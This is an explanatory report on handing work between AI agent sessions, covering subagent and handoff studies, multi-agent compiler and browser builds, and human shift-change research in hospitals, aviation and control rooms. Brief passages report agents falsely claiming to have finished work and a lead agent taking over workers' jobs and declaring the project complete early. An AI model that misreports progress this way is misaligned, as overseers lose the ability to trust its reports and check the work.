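Skill packages are folders of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of job. An agent can load a package into its own context and follow it, or give the package and the job's input to a subagent. In tests with stronger models, such as GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, using subagents lowered the peak context size on more than 80% of tasks. It also used more tokens in total, because the main agent had to repeat information it already held.

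Less text didn't always lead to better work. With the benchmark's human-written packages, few of which state the job's inputs or outputs, loading the instructions matched or beat subagents for every model. When the researchers made packages that specified the inputs, outputs and procedure, subagents did better, especially with smaller models. Subagents also lost less accuracy when the researchers added unneeded tools to the context.

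The researchers made the new packages from logs of agents that had already solved the tasks, and managed to do so for 64 of the 87. Whoever divided the work into pieces therefore knew how it would go. The billing company would have to describe session 31 before anyone had found out that blank end dates matter. It could get around this by having a single agent finish one table first, then writing the instructions for the other tables from that agent's log.

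### A lecture from 497 tasks earlier

Even a well-drawn piece may need a fact that turned up long before. StuLife is a benchmark that follows a simulated student through a semester of 1,284 tasks in a fixed order. Of these, 939 count towards the score, and 207 of them need information that the agent last saw more than 50 tasks earlier. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness as a Language*, ran the benchmark with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and four ways of carrying information forward:

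| What passes between tasks | Passed, all 939 | Passed, the 207 with distant facts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.5% | 24.8% | $4 |
| Whatever each agent copies into its subagent's brief | 60.0% | 32.0% | $13 |
| A memory system that the agent can search | 70.9% | 61.8% | $42 |
| The complete record, which the agent can search with code | 72.6% | 69.9% | $18 |

The last row is the researchers' own design, JAZ, which is effectively a chain. When an agent's context is nearly full, it starts a fresh agent to do all the remaining work and passes on the record of every session so far. The new agent holds the record as data and looks things up in it instead of reading it through.

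A poor handoff did much less harm on the 732 tasks that didn't depend on distant facts. By subtraction, agents that inherited nothing passed about 60% of these tasks, and agents with either searchable system passed about 73%. On the other 207 tasks, agents with the complete record scored 45 points higher than agents with nothing. The benchmark is designed to test recall, so the share of real work that depends on distant facts may be smaller than the fifth seen here. But the result suggests that most pieces of a long project can succeed after a thin handoff, while a minority fail badly.

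One of those was task 1,282, a final exam question about made-up protocols from the student's lectures. The relevant lecture was task 785. In one run the JAZ agent reached the exam after 69 handoffs, searched the record for the protocols' names, found the lectures in one turn and answered correctly in the next. The agents that briefed one another by copying had lost the instruction to keep a record. They had also lost the warning that the protocols were fictional, so the last agent answered from general knowledge and got it wrong. The memory system searched, but it returned the exam question itself and lectures on protocols with similar names.

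The 69 fresh starts did no visible harm to an agent that could still reach the original text, which is good news for chains. But the exam question helped by naming the protocols to search for. In the billing project, nothing prompts session 31 to search the record of session 12 for blank end dates.

### Two thousand sessions and a compiler

Benchmarks like these divide the work in advance, but agents on large software projects have had to find the pieces as they went. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The compiler is 100,000 lines of Rust and can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three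 types of processor. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The design resembled sixteen parallel chains of about 125 sessions each. A simple loop started a new session in a fresh container whenever the last one ended. There was no orchestrator, and the agents didn't message one another. They shared a code repository, with progress notes that each session had to keep up to date. An agent claimed a job by writing a small text file, did the work, merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted the file. The agents mostly picked whatever seemed to be the next obvious problem.

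Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent most of his effort on the tests. He writes that with no person watching, the program that judges the work has to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem." He had the test program print only a few lines and put the rest of its output in files, because long printouts would have filled the agents' contexts. By default, it ran a small random sample of the tests, because Claude would otherwise spend hours running all of them.

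While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, which is in effect one enormous test. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random few with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in those few files, and an agent could narrow it down from there. This let the agents work on different bugs again. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took another round of tests.

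Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting code that broke existing functions, but he couldn't fix several remaining faults, and he thinks the project came close to the limit of what the model could do. Claude never got the code for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors small enough, so the compiler calls GCC for that stage. Even with all its optimisations turned off, GCC produces faster programs than Claude's compiler does. According to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM, reviewed the code and called it "a competent textbook implementation".

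### Hundreds of agents and a browser

Cursor, which makes a code editor, tried a larger project and recorded more of its failures. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes agents that spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch, with hundreds working at once. They wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin doesn't give a price but says the experiments used trillions of tokens. At the average of about $9 per million tokens that Carlini paid, one trillion tokens would cost around $9 million, although Cursor used other models and may have paid far less.

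Lin first had a single agent write a plan for the browser, then kept telling it to carry on. He reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agent wrote good code in small pieces, but lost track of what it was doing and often said it had finished when it was nowhere near done.

His first team had no hierarchy. The agents claimed jobs in a shared file and locked the file while they changed it. They held the lock too long or forgot to release it, so twenty agents did the work of one to three. Without locks the agents waited less, but they chose small, safe changes and none took on the hard parts. Carlini's agents claimed jobs through files without this trouble, perhaps because each job had its own file and the repository software rejected a second claim.

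The next design had a planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge. It worked better, but all the agents had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change when they discovered something new. Lin then had the lead agent do the planning as well. It began to sleep at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project complete too early. He attributes this to the agent having too many roles at once.

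In the design that lasted, planners never write code. A planner studies the current state of the browser and issues specific tasks, and it can pass part of its area to another planner. A worker completes one task in its own copy of the code and writes a single handoff to the planner that assigned it. The handoff covers what the worker did, what it found, any concerns and any departures from the brief. This is one answer to the problem Yan at Cognition left open of how a discovery reaches the agents it affects, but a discovery reaches other workers only if a planner puts it in a task. Lin still found that the system needed occasional fresh starts to correct drift and tunnel vision.

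One of Lin's findings seems to go against checking every handoff. When the harness required every change to be free of errors before an agent could submit it, a single typo could halt all work because many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. Lin let small errors through instead. He says their number stayed low and steady because other agents soon fixed them, and he recommends a separate clean-up before release. The errors he mentions, such as a typo or a changed interface, are ones the next agent runs into, so his approach doesn't help with an error that no agent notices, such as the wrong rule for blank dates.

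The worst failures came from the instructions. The agents gave the first browser a structure that could not be extended into a full browser, so they had to build a later version differently. When told to implement the official web standards, they spent their time on features that hardly any site uses. They also paid too little attention to speed until Lin added explicit instructions and time limits. The programmer Simon Willison, in a note that Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reposts, found the rendered Google home page mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon beside one.

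Carlini's and Lin's projects show that many sessions can produce something large that mostly works, but not that many sessions beat one, because neither man gave a single long-running agent the same budget and time. Both work for companies that sell the tools, and a company is less likely to write about a group of agents that produced nothing.

### Work with no answer to compare against

A compiler and a browser are unusually well suited to being built across many sessions. Decades of compiler writing have left large test suites and an existing compiler to check results against. Browsers have published standards with accompanying tests, which Willison calls "the cheat code". In both projects the product was itself made of files, so the sessions could find nearly everything they needed there. An agent that joined in the second week learned what the others had done by reading and running the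 code.

Moving existing software to a new language or framework has the same advantage, because the old version defines what the new one should do. In July 2026 one engineer used about 50 automated workflows to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust in 11 days. Cursor used agents to move its own editor from one interface framework to another in a little over three weeks, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. That change had passed the automatic tests when Lin wrote about it, but he said it still needed careful review.

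The projects went worst where no such answer existed. No test suite could have shown that the first browser's structure was a dead end. Carlini assigned one agent to make the compiled programs faster and another to criticise the design, but he still lists speed and code quality among the project's weaknesses. Research is even harder, since METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. In such work, sixty sessions could each follow their briefs and together produce consistent, well-documented work on the wrong question. A single agent could make the same mistake, but it is harder to notice in a chain because no session sees enough of the project to doubt the brief.

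Companies can make more of their work checkable. OpenAI reports that when its coding agent Codex built a product, people's capacity to test it became the bottleneck. Its engineers therefore gave the agent access to the application's screens and logs, and a way to start and use a separate copy of the application for each change. A session can then observe some things that a person would otherwise have to judge, although someone still has to tell it what the screen should look like.

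The billing project is better suited to splitting than most because the old system has produced the right, or at least accepted, answer for every invoice the company ever sent. The company can run both systems on last year's accounts and compare the results. It can also use Carlini's method, running new code for a few tables and old code for the rest, so that a wrong invoice can be traced to those few. A wrong rule for blank end dates would show up the first time a customer's invoice went missing. The comparison can't check anything the new system is supposed to do differently, such as a new discount scheme. For those parts, someone at the company has to write down the right answers before the first session starts.

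## What a new session has to rediscover

Comparing invoices can show the billing company that its new system is wrong, but not why session 12 wrote the conversion as it did or which test results it had reason to trust. A later session has to work this out again unless someone passes it on. Researchers have measured the effects of this repeated work, mostly on jobs much smaller than the billing project.

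### Taking over half-finished repairs

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted one agent partway through fixing a bug and gave the job to another. From SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests hidden from the agent, they chose 75 bugs that would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours to fix. The first agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model. They interrupted it after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result following an edit, and after its first edit in response to a failed test. Only 31 runs reached the third point, so there were 181 interruptions.

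At each interruption they froze the files and started four successors. All four had the original bug report and the files as the first agent left them. One had nothing else, and the other three each had one kind of record:

- The full trace contained every command, output and message up to that point.
- The free summary was a model's account of the trace in its own words.
- The structured note had fixed fields. A program filled in the changed files, the last test command and its result. A model filled in how it understood the problem, what it had done, which errors it had seen, what was still uncertain, what might need undoing and what to do next.

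They repeated this with successors running on three small models, Qwen, Gemma and Devstral, for 2,172 runs in total. Each model cell gives the median number of events (the agent's actions and their results) and the share of runs that ended with the bug fixed.

| What the successor gets | First prompt, in characters | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 7,200 | 99 events, 46% | 49 events, 43% | 175 events, 34% |
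| Files and full trace | 87,000 | 41 events, 52% | 21 events, 49% | 73 events, 49% |
| Files and free summary | 9,800 | 53 events, 51% | 33 events, 44% | 123 events, 44% |
| Files and structured note | 10,000 | 55 events, 51% | 39 events, 44% | 125 events, 45% |

Giving the successor any of the records cut the number of events by 20% to 59%. Prompt tokens, which count all the text the model reads at each call, including text it has read before, fell by 42% to 63%. A successor with only the files starts with the shortest prompt, but it has to reopen files and rerun tests to find out what happened, and each step adds text that it rereads at every later call. The savings held when the researchers repeated 40 of the handoffs three times each, and when Gemma or Devstral did the first part of the job.

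These figures leave out the tokens used to write the notes, but including them would change little. A typical trace is about 80,000 characters, or some 20,000 tokens, while a summary saved the successor between 400,000 and 1.6 million tokens.

The full trace saved the most events, but it would be impractical in a long chain. If each billing session left a trace of that length, session 40 would start with about three million characters of traces, or nearly 800,000 tokens. For Qwen, both kinds of note already used fewer total tokens than the trace.

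Successors with a record also fixed more bugs, but the gains were smaller and less consistent. The full trace helped all three models, by 6 to 15 percentage points. The two kinds of note produced gains clearly larger than chance only for Devstral.

The overall success rates also make takeover look easier than it was, because at 61 of the 181 interruptions the first agent had already fixed the bug and the successor only had to leave the fix alone. At 110 others, the first agent hadn't finished but hadn't broken any working code either. Successors with only the files finished the work in 14% to 24% of these cases, and the best record raised this to between 24% and 28%, depending on the model.

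When Devstral had only the files, it ended with the bug unfixed at 14 of the 61 points where the first agent had already fixed it, but with a free summary it did so only once. Summaries brought Devstral 17 extra successes, 13 from preserving finished work and three from completing unfinished work. A short note that a piece is finished and tested may therefore help a chain more than a long account of how the agent did it.

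Taking over was hardest after a failed test, when successors with only the files needed the most events. A changed file doesn't show that a test failed before the change, or which one.

No single kind of record worked best on every bug. On one bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, only the successor with the full trace succeeded. On another Sphinx bug, only the successor with the structured note succeeded, because the note identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubt about the partial fix. On a bug in the testing tool pytest, the successors with the full trace and the free summary both fixed it, but the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and that successor failed. KC and Budathoki also saw successors trust a predecessor's mistaken explanation and reach a dead end, despite instructions in every prompt to check it.

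### Against an agent that nobody interrupted

KC and Budathoki compare every record with having only the files, so their study measures how much a note helps after a handoff. They don't compare any handoff with an agent that did the whole job without stopping, so the study can't show whether handing off itself helps or hurts. Qwen fixed the bug in 51% of runs with a free summary. That result is consistent with Qwen fixing it in 65% of runs without a handoff, which would mean handing off lost a lot even with good notes, or in 45%, which would mean a fresh start helped.

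The length of the first agents' runs is the closest substitute for a baseline of starting from nothing. The median run lasted 107 events for Qwen, 49 for Gemma and 167 for Devstral, compared with 99, 49 and 175 for successors that had only the files. If the first agents' figures cover complete runs, as they seem to, successors with only the files did about as much work as agents that started from nothing.

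The interruptions also came at bad moments, more like a context reset when the window fills up mid-job than the end of a planned session. A company that ends each billing session once a table is converted and tested would leave the next session much less to reconstruct.

*Switch-SWE* (2026) includes an uninterrupted control, but it tests task switching within one continuous session. It gives agents 200 repair tasks in two versions. In one, the agent goes through the stages of a task in order. In the other, it works on other unfinished tasks from the same project before returning. Seven agents solved an average of 11.5 percentage points fewer tasks after switching, even though each task had its own copy of the files. An agent can therefore lose track of its own work without any handoff, which is a reason to give each session one job, whoever does the next one.

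Fresh sessions can do better than an agent that keeps its context. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents rebuild three hard programs: a viewer for differences between files, a tool that shrinks web style sheets, and a compiler. Whenever an agent stopped, the harness told it to carry on, for up to 20 hours. In one arrangement, the same agent resumed its conversation each time. In another, a chain of fresh sessions inherited the code but not the conversation.

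In tests by Lyu and colleagues, the chain made faster early progress on all three programs with both generations of OpenAI model. With the newer model, it also finished clearly ahead on the difference viewer. The resumed agent tended to keep making small edits to the same code for little gain.

This seems to contradict the bug-fixing results, but the conditions made it much easier for a fresh session to continue the work. Each agent had a working copy of the program it was rebuilding, so it could run that copy to check what was correct instead of asking why its predecessor had done something. The models were also far stronger than Qwen3.6-27B. Each chain had only one or two runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that clearing the context always sets the work back. The billing company's old system also gives it a working copy.

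### Writing for a reader you can't question

A note is quick to read, but the agent that writes it has to guess what the reader will want to know. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) tested this in a small simulation. An agent moved 10, 50 or 200 database tables, one at a time, and partway through found a setting that it had to keep using. Then it started a job that would take hours, and stopped. When it resumed, it had to give the job's identifier, the number of tables it had moved, the next table in the plan and the setting. The table shows how many of 20 runs got all four right.

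| What the agent resumed from | 10 tables | 50 tables | 200 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its full history | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| A note of its own choosing | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| A note written to a checklist of the four facts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| "Waiting for the migration job to finish" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 200 tables, the agent that resumed from a checklist note read about 640 tokens, against 8,308 for the full history. But the handoff used more tokens in total, 10,978 against 9,401, because the agent first had to write the note, which presumably meant rereading its history. A note that is used only once can therefore take more tokens than it saves. The saving should grow in a long chain, because each later session starts from a short note instead of a longer and longer history, but Hunt and colleagues didn't test repeated handoffs.

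The notes that the agent wrote without a checklist were mostly good. Of the 19 failed notes at 200 tables, 17 had the job, the next table and the setting right, and lacked only the number of tables moved. An agent can work out that number while it has its history, so it has little reason to write it down, but the number is lost once the harness clears the history. The agent could leave the rule for blank end dates out of session 12's note for the same reason.

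The checklist did so well partly because the people who wrote it also set the questions, so it listed exactly the four facts the agent would have to supply. The perfect scores therefore show that a model can fill in a form reliably, but not that anyone can draw up the right form in advance. The company could require each session to list every rule it chose for missing or strange values. That would catch the blank dates, but only because somebody thought to ask about missing values. In practice, such lists grow after something goes wrong.

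The pilot also used only one small model and a made-up task, and all three researchers work for Corvic, whose product includes the board they describe. Even a perfect score over 20 runs is consistent with a true success rate as low as 84%.

According to their report on the real board, agents had delegated 16 jobs, mostly compiling documents, and three had failed. The board listed all three as "done" because the system marked a job done whenever the worker stopped. A field that a program fills in can be wrong if the program's rule is wrong, and the next session in a chain may then build on work that was never finished.

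Fixed notes also go out of date. Many software projects keep a standing file of instructions that every new session reads. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for practitioners, lists two studies of such files that found null or conflicting results. It also reports that one of its author's files contained three inconsistent counts of the same collection.

### Pointing to the work instead of describing it

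A session can write less if the next one can look at the results themselves. In *Pack Light, CarryOn*, Lu, McAuley and Zhang (2026) built a harness around this idea. When its agent's context grows, the harness replaces the older part with three things. The first is a set of records of reusable objects, which may be:

- a file, with a pointer to it and the conditions under which it can be used;
- a finding, stored in the record along with its source;
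- a state inside an application, such as a half-completed form, with directions for getting back to it.

The second is a short list of goals, constraints and unfinished work that the objects don't capture. The third is the text of the most recent actions, word for word.

One model call picks out results from the agent's work that look reusable, a program checks what it can (for example, that a file exists and has changed), and another model call writes the records. Unchanged records carry over as they are, which avoids repeatedly summarising a summary and losing a little more each time. About 80% of the records present after each round were old ones that the harness had kept or updated. The harness also keeps the original history in a log.

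Lu and colleagues tested the harness with Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks that typically take a person about an hour and a half. The agent's average partial-completion score rose from 43.9% to 49.7%, and its cost fell by 36%. The harness costs more than it saves at first and breaks even somewhere under 200 turns, so it may not save money in a short session.

The kind of record mattered in a comparison on 40 of the tasks. An agent with no extra compression scored 50.3%, while one that continued from an ordinary summary scored 44.9%. A summary that followed the same principles as the new harness scored 50.9%, and the full harness scored 55.9%. These differences are modest for 40 tasks, and the agent fully completed 22.5% of the tasks both with the full harness and with no extra compression.

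The researchers also hid the object records from the agent. It made 24% more calls, and its partial score fell to 44.6%. In one task, the agent had to choose prizes from a catalogue. It had read all the prices, worked out a plan and started entering it when the harness compressed its context without the records. The agent then wrote "I don't actually have the item prices confirmed", opened the catalogue again and spent more than a dozen steps recovering the same prices. With the records, it carried on with the plan. Hiding the list of goals and constraints lowered the score by about as much, to 44.0%, but barely changed the number of calls.

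For the billing project, one such record would point to the converted subscription table and give the conditions for using it. Another would hold the rule for blank end dates, with the invoices that support it. Session 31 could then check the rule against those invoices instead of trusting a sentence in a note. The model that watches for reusable results would still have to identify the rule as reusable. The evidence also comes from one agent compressing its own context, with one model, so a handoff to a new session might go less smoothly.

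### Keeping the whole record

If nobody can predict which details will matter, the harness can keep everything and let later sessions search it. The agent with the complete record in the student benchmark worked this way. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) tests a simpler version, in which an agent continues from an ordinary summary but can also search a plain text file of everything that has happened. It compares this method with several others after training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on each.

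In the hardest test, the agent read up to 968,000 tokens of records through a context window of about 33,000 tokens, and learned what it would have to answer only afterward. Agents that could search the full log found exact values 97% of the time, compared with 14% for agents that had only their summaries. On questions about service logs, such as how many entries met a condition, the scores were 95% and 7%.

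Searching helped much less when a summary already contained the answer. On questions about another agent's recorded work, many of them about causes and changes, the searching agent and the agent with only summaries were just 0.9 points apart, and the searching agent used 2.3 times as many tokens. Yang and colleagues also report a gain of 8.8 points from searching on research sessions with three questions. But most of that gain comes from training having made the agent with only summaries worse. Its score fell from 45.2% to 38.1%, while the trained searching agent scored 46.9%.

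A log therefore best preserves names, numbers and exact settings, the kind of fact that was missing from the migration notes. With a log, session 12's note would only have to mention that it had chosen a rule for blank end dates, and session 31 could search for the rest. The note would still need a phrase that leads the reader to look, because the search matches text, not meaning.

The company also has to protect the log. It may contain customer data the agent saw while working, and it is useful only if nothing alters it. *When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories* (2026) describes a system whose history was supposed to be append-only, but whose repair routine could rewrite the whole file without keeping a backup. An intact history also helps people investigate mistakes. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a design for storing agents' histories, gives the example of an agent that breaks a rule because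 the message containing the rule was summarised away. Only the original text can show which summary dropped it.

Even a perfect log doesn't show which entries are still true. Suppose session 12 records that a blank end date means "still active", and session 25 finds that for one old product it means "cancelled". A search for "end date" would find both entries. But the tool that Yang and colleagues built returns matches in chronological order, ten at a time unless the agent asks for more, so a session that stopped at the first page could find the old rule, miss the correction and keep invoicing customers who had left.

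## What shift changes in medicine, aviation and software show

Hospitals, airlines and control rooms divide continuous work into shifts because people need sleep. Researchers have studied handoffs between people for decades, in far larger numbers than handoffs between agents, and have often measured harm to patients instead of benchmark scores. But people tire, forget things and go home, so only some of the findings apply to the billing project.

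### Structured handoffs on hospital wards

I-PASS is a script for doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action items, situational awareness with contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver, where the incoming doctor sums up what they heard. Starmer and colleagues introduced it, along with training, in nine residency programmes (hospital training for new doctors) and published the results in 2014. According to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (harm that better care would have avoided) by 30%.

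If the script caused the whole drop, weak handoffs had been contributing to at least 23% of the errors in those programmes. But Starmer and colleagues compared the same programmes before and after the change, so anything else that improved in the meantime could account for part of the drop.

Later studies mostly show that the handoffs themselves get better. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) graded 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of the nine elements they checked improved, and doctors were still following the format 18 months later, but rates of readmission, urinary infection and blood clots did not change significantly. Every element of the handoff improved in *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital. Getting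 doctors to complete a form is much easier than improving patients' health, and complications have many causes besides bad handoffs, so a study can easily miss a modest benefit to patients.

Doctors also stop using the script. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the method's most obvious limitation, and cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

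### Changing the anaesthetist during an operation

During a long operation, one anaesthetist may permanently take over from another. *Enhancing Physician Satisfaction and Patient Safety* cites rates of 2% to 40% of operations. It also summarises a 2018 study by Jones and colleagues of 313,066 adults who had major surgery. For every 15 patients whose anaesthetist handed over, one additional patient died, was readmitted or had a major complication within 30 days. If each of the billing project's 59 handoffs carried a one-in-15 chance of serious harm, there would be a 98% chance of serious harm from at least one of them.

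Other large studies support Jones's findings. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, which covers 102,156 heart-surgery patients in Ontario, reports more deaths at 30 days and at one year after a handover. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes* pools 13 studies of past records with one randomised trial. It reports a 44% higher risk of adverse outcomes for patients with a handover, but cautions about the designs of the studies.

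Clinicians don't hand over patients at random, so past records can make handovers look more harmful than they are. Suppose a hospital does 500 short operations and 500 long ones, and complications follow 10% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones, with or without a handover. If the anaesthetist changes in 10% of the short operations and 60% of the long ones, complications will follow 36% of operations with a handover and 19% of those without, so handovers would seem to nearly double the risk.

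Researchers adjust for recorded differences like these. But an operation that starts to go wrong takes longer and may run into a shift change as a result. O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, examined 12,111 operations at two hospitals to see how much such factors as the patient's other illnesses and the time of day matter. They found no association between handoffs and complications.

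HandiCAP, a randomised trial published in 2022, removed the problem by randomly choosing which patients had a complete handover. Patients with a handover had no more deaths, readmissions or serious complications than those who kept the same anaesthetist. Randomisation makes this much better evidence about cause than the larger studies of records. But staff in a trial know they are being watched and may take more care, so the result doesn't show that every handover is safe. Most likely, a planned handover between qualified doctors does little harm, and much of the harm in the records comes from the kind of operation that leads to one.

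A company studying its own agents' logs would face the same problem. A struggling agent reads more files and triggers more errors, which fills its context and forces a reset. Jobs with many handoffs would therefore fail more often even if the handoffs were harmless. To measure any harm from handoffs, the company would have to assign them at random and leave some jobs uninterrupted. KC and Budathoki's bug-fixing experiment had no uninterrupted jobs.

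### Tired doctors or more handoffs

American hospitals used to keep residents at work for 30 hours at a stretch. As *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety* explains, the body that oversees their training limited them in 2003 to an average of 80 hours a week and 24 hours a shift, plus four hours to transfer patients safely. Shorter shifts reduce the risk from tired doctors but add risk by requiring more handoffs.

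The evidence that tiredness harms performance comes mostly from laboratories. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* describes an analysis of 60 sleep-loss studies with nearly 2,000 participants. After less than 30 hours awake, participants did about 1.5 standard deviations worse on a wide range of tests, though doctors' performance fell less than other people's.

Trials in hospitals have given much less clear results. FIRST, in surgery, and iCOMPARE, in internal medicine, randomly assigned whole training programmes to the standard limits or to flexible rules that let residents stay longer. Patients did no worse under the flexible rules. ROSTERS, in children's intensive care, compared schedules with and without long shifts, and serious errors by residents were more common without them. Residents also had more patients each on those schedules, and the difference in errors disappeared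 once the researchers adjusted for that.

Even the effect of shorter shifts on the doctors is uncertain. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a systematic review, lists six randomised trials of residents' sleep, fatigue and attention. In one, paediatric residents on shorter shifts had fewer lapses of attention, and in another, residents on shorter shifts slept more while on call. Two trials found no significant differences in fatigue, and one found no significant differences in chronic sleep loss or alertness.

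These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A laboratory test isolates sleep loss, while a new schedule changes how long doctors sleep, how often they hand over and how many patients each one has. Nurses and senior doctors also catch many of residents' mistakes before they harm a patient, so death rates may barely change when residents' attention changes. An unchanged death rate could mean that neither fatigue nor handoffs matter much, or that a drop in mistakes from fatigue offset an increase in information lost at handoffs.

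The same applies to an experiment with session length. If the billing company cut its sessions from four hours to two and the number of errors stayed the same, it couldn't conclude that the extra handoffs caused no errors. The cleaner contexts of shorter sessions might have prevented as many errors as the handoffs added.

### Forty-seven missing screws

On the night of 10 September 1991, mechanics at Continental Express in Houston were replacing the de-icing strips on the tail of an Embraer 120 airliner. The next morning the aircraft broke up in flight over Texas, killing all 14 people on board. In *Britt Airways, Inc., d/b/a Continental Express Flight 2574 In-Flight Structural Breakup* (1992), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructs the shift change from staff interviews.

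To replace a strip, mechanics had to remove the front edge of that half of the tailplane, which was attached by about 47 screws on top and as many underneath. An inspector on the evening shift volunteered to help two mechanics. He removed the upper screws on the right side, then walked across the tail and removed those on the left. Nobody removed the lower screws on the left, so that front edge stayed in place, and people on the ground, 20 feet below, couldn't see that its upper screws were missing.

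The night shift had several chances to find out:

- The evening shift had two supervisors, one of them in charge of this aircraft. Around ten o'clock the night supervisor asked the other one whether work had started on the left side. He looked up at the tail and said no.
- The night inspector came in early and read the inspectors' handover sheet before the evening inspector had written on it. The entry, when it came, was "helped the mechanic remove the deice boots", with no mention of screws.
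- One of the evening mechanics reported to the wrong supervisor, who told him to brief a night mechanic instead. That man never got the job. He passed the message to a colleague, who later didn't remember hearing it.
- The mechanic who did get the job went to ask what the evening shift had done, and he too asked the wrong supervisor.
- Each job had a card with space on the back for unfinished work. These cards were in the night shift's package, because the evening shift had started the job early to help out, so the evening mechanics never had them to write on.

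The night shift finished the right side outdoors in the dark. An inspector climbed onto the tail to help and didn't notice the empty screw holes on the left. The first flight of the morning flew no faster than 216 knots and landed safely. On the return flight the aircraft reached 260 knots, which was within its limits, and the left front edge of the tail tore off.

According to the NTSB, a proper handover by any one of four people on the evening shift would probably have prevented the crash. Four independent checks that each caught 90% of mistakes would together miss one in 10,000. The four handovers failed together because many staff at the airline had stopped following its procedures, which the NTSB judged adequate. Board member John Lauber dissented because he thought senior management had helped cause the crash. The airline had left the posts of lead mechanic and lead inspector empty,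 and he considered the resulting "melange of crossed lines of supervision, communications and control" the most important cause.

The inspector also weakened a check by helping to remove screws, because that left nobody on his shift inspecting the work. Later, the night inspector only walked around the tail. He believed that replacing a strip didn't require a full inspection, although someone had circled "yes" for a full inspection on the job's card.

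Much of this was not visible in the paper records. An FAA team inspected the airline's maintenance shortly after the crash and reported very few safety deficiencies. The NTSB thought the team might have learned more by following randomly chosen jobs from start to finish and watching a shift change.

### Ten minutes of questions

Air traffic controllers were also changing shifts when the aircraft disappeared from radar. Two outgoing controllers and the one relieving them saw it happen on the same screen during their briefing, and the new controller began calling the crew.

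In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) looked for 21 handover strategies in notes from more than 400 hours of observation at space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, a railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre. They found 19 of the strategies in use somewhere, at least when staff thought they were needed.

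In all four workplaces, people handed over face to face, and the update usually took between one and 15 minutes. The incoming person had to ask questions before taking over because the outgoing person could rarely be reached afterwards. Incoming staff typically checked the current displays and read recent log entries before the update, so they had questions ready. Staff put off other work until the update was over. They showed who was in charge by swapping seats or plugging in a headset. One ambulance dispatcher said that plugging in too early was "almost insulting".

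Mission control had the most thorough handoffs. The outgoing controller wrote a paragraph in the log before the update, and the two controllers then worked side by side for an hour. Others listening on the audio system could correct any errors they heard. Controllers also passed on their team's position on decisions that might come up again. In one case, the outgoing controller explained that the team wanted a power unit with a hydraulic leak switched off before the shuttle reentered the atmosphere, so that the next controller could defend that choice.

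This is the kind of information about blank end dates that session 12's note might leave out.

Handoffs can also help people catch mistakes. Patterson and colleagues describe an earlier study of 16 shuttle handoffs in which controllers asked 75 questions. Eight of these were attempts to detect an error, such as "Do you know that for sure?" Someone arriving fresh is more likely to notice when the previous person is fixed on a wrong explanation.

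Patterson and colleagues didn't test whether any of the strategies prevents accidents, and they had collected most of the notes for other purposes. They found no examples of two strategies on their list, repeating information back and covering topics in the same order every time, which I-PASS asks doctors to do. Either control rooms could do better, or experienced people with good displays don't need a script. In Ohio State University's *Strategies could make for safer shift changes at hospitals*, Patterson says that "the problem isn't the changeover itself" and that hospitals need better ways of doing it. She points out that other high-risk industries could have made people work longer hours for continuity and chose not to.

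### Software teams in different places

*An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) measured how long software changes took, from first edit to last, in two departments of Lucent, a telecoms company. In the first, changes made at a single site took an average of five days, and changes involving two or more sites took 12.7. In the second, the averages were seven and 18 days.

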